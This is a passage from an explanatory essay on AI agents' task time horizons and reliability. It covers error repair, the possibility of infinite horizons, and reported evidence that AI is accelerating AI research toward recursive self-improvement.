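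Ambiguous instructions set a similar limit. If a manager asks an agent to send a file to Anna and the company has two Annas, more careful work won't reveal which one the manager meant. The agent has to ask, or find out from earlier messages. But some requests seem ambiguous only to a weak model. Kwa and colleagues describe a task that asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o looked for the tallest one built that year, while the later model o1-preview correctly included older buildings.

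For some work, nobody can say exactly what counts as a failure. METR had several people grade the same changes to its code, as if deciding whether to accept them. Outside contractors' grades had a correlation of only 50 to 60 percent, while the code maintainers' grades had a correlation of 88 to 91 percent. If two experts disagree about one result in twenty, an agent can't have four nines by both experts' standards. We can still judge one design or essay better than another, but a count of nines doesn't describe the difference. Counting nines remains useful for the parts that have right answers, such as the sums in a business plan or the quotations in a history book.

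### Can the horizon become unlimited?

Accuracy can't rise above 100 percent, but the horizon grows with 1/(1 − *p*), which has no upper limit. If errors are permanent, the horizon is still finite at any accuracy below 100 percent, but a system that can repair its errors may have no limit on its horizon.

Kwa and colleagues imagine an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that can complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least X percent. No task is too long for such a system, so its time horizon at X percent is infinite by definition. They infer that if anyone builds one, time horizons must first grow faster than exponentially, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

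This does not explain how a system would reach an infinite horizon. Kwa and colleagues stress that such a horizon doesn't mean unlimited ability. A system with an infinite 50 percent horizon could fail half of its tasks at every length, a reliability of 0.3 nines.

The most plausible way to get there is to repair errors. In Miranda's model, described earlier, a system's chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*), where *e* is its chance of an error at each step and *r* its chance of recovering. If a system repairs errors as fast as it makes them, its chance of being on track settles at 50 percent, so its 50 percent horizon is unlimited but its 80 percent horizon is not. For an unlimited 80 percent horizon, it has to repair errors four times as fast as it makes them, and for an unlimited 99 percent horizon, 99 times as fast.

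The model assumes that the system can eventually find and undo every error. If it can't, the errors that remain permanent set the horizon. With 99 percent step accuracy:

| Share of errors that are permanent | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69 steps |
| 10% | 693 steps |
| 1% | 6,931 steps |
| 0.1% | 69,314 steps |
| None | unlimited |

The formula applies to every system except one that repairs all its errors. Real work almost always includes some steps that can't be undone, so an unlimited horizon is more plausible for writing software in a test environment than for running a business.

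Repairs also have to do more good than harm, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends that evaluations record the correct answers a model spoils as well as the errors it repairs. METR's horizons already include any recovery an agent makes during a run, so a forecaster who adds a bonus for error correction to METR's trend would count some of that recovery twice.

The horizon can rise suddenly without a sudden rise in ability. Suppose a system goes off track on 1 percent of steps and, once off track, has a 0.9 percent chance of returning at each step. Its chance of being on track settles at 47 percent, and its 50 percent horizon is about 156 steps. If the chance of returning rises to 1.1 percent, the chance of being on track settles at 52 percent and the horizon becomes infinite, although the system succeeds only slightly more often on very long tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues described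 the same effect, in which a smooth improvement looks sudden when it crosses a threshold.

### What it would mean for the speed of progress

The horizon can become infinite within a few years only if doublings take less and less time. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years. If every doubling takes 131 days, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in the same period.

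Past data can't rule out the accelerating version. When Kwa and colleagues fitted curves to the horizons of models from 2019 to 2025, an exponential fitted very well and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, fitted poorly. But they had only 12 leading models to fit, and they note that the early part of a faster-than-exponential curve can look like an exponential. They also thought that limits on computing power could slow the trend and that AI that does AI research could speed it up. They expected substantial automation of that research once horizons reached tens of hours.

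The last of these may have begun. According to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. Mowshowitz calculates that this is several months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

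Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI can speed up research long before it has an unlimited horizon or many nines. In October, for example, OpenAI's agents were well short of one nine on its researchers' tasks.

An unlimited horizon would help most with projects that run for months and give little feedback. It would not by itself supply the computing power for experiments or the judgement to choose good ones. The estimated speed-up also depends on a choice of scale, because it relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis argues that the distance between two scores on that index depends on Epoch's formula for combining benchmarks, and that an apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from the benchmarks rather than the models.
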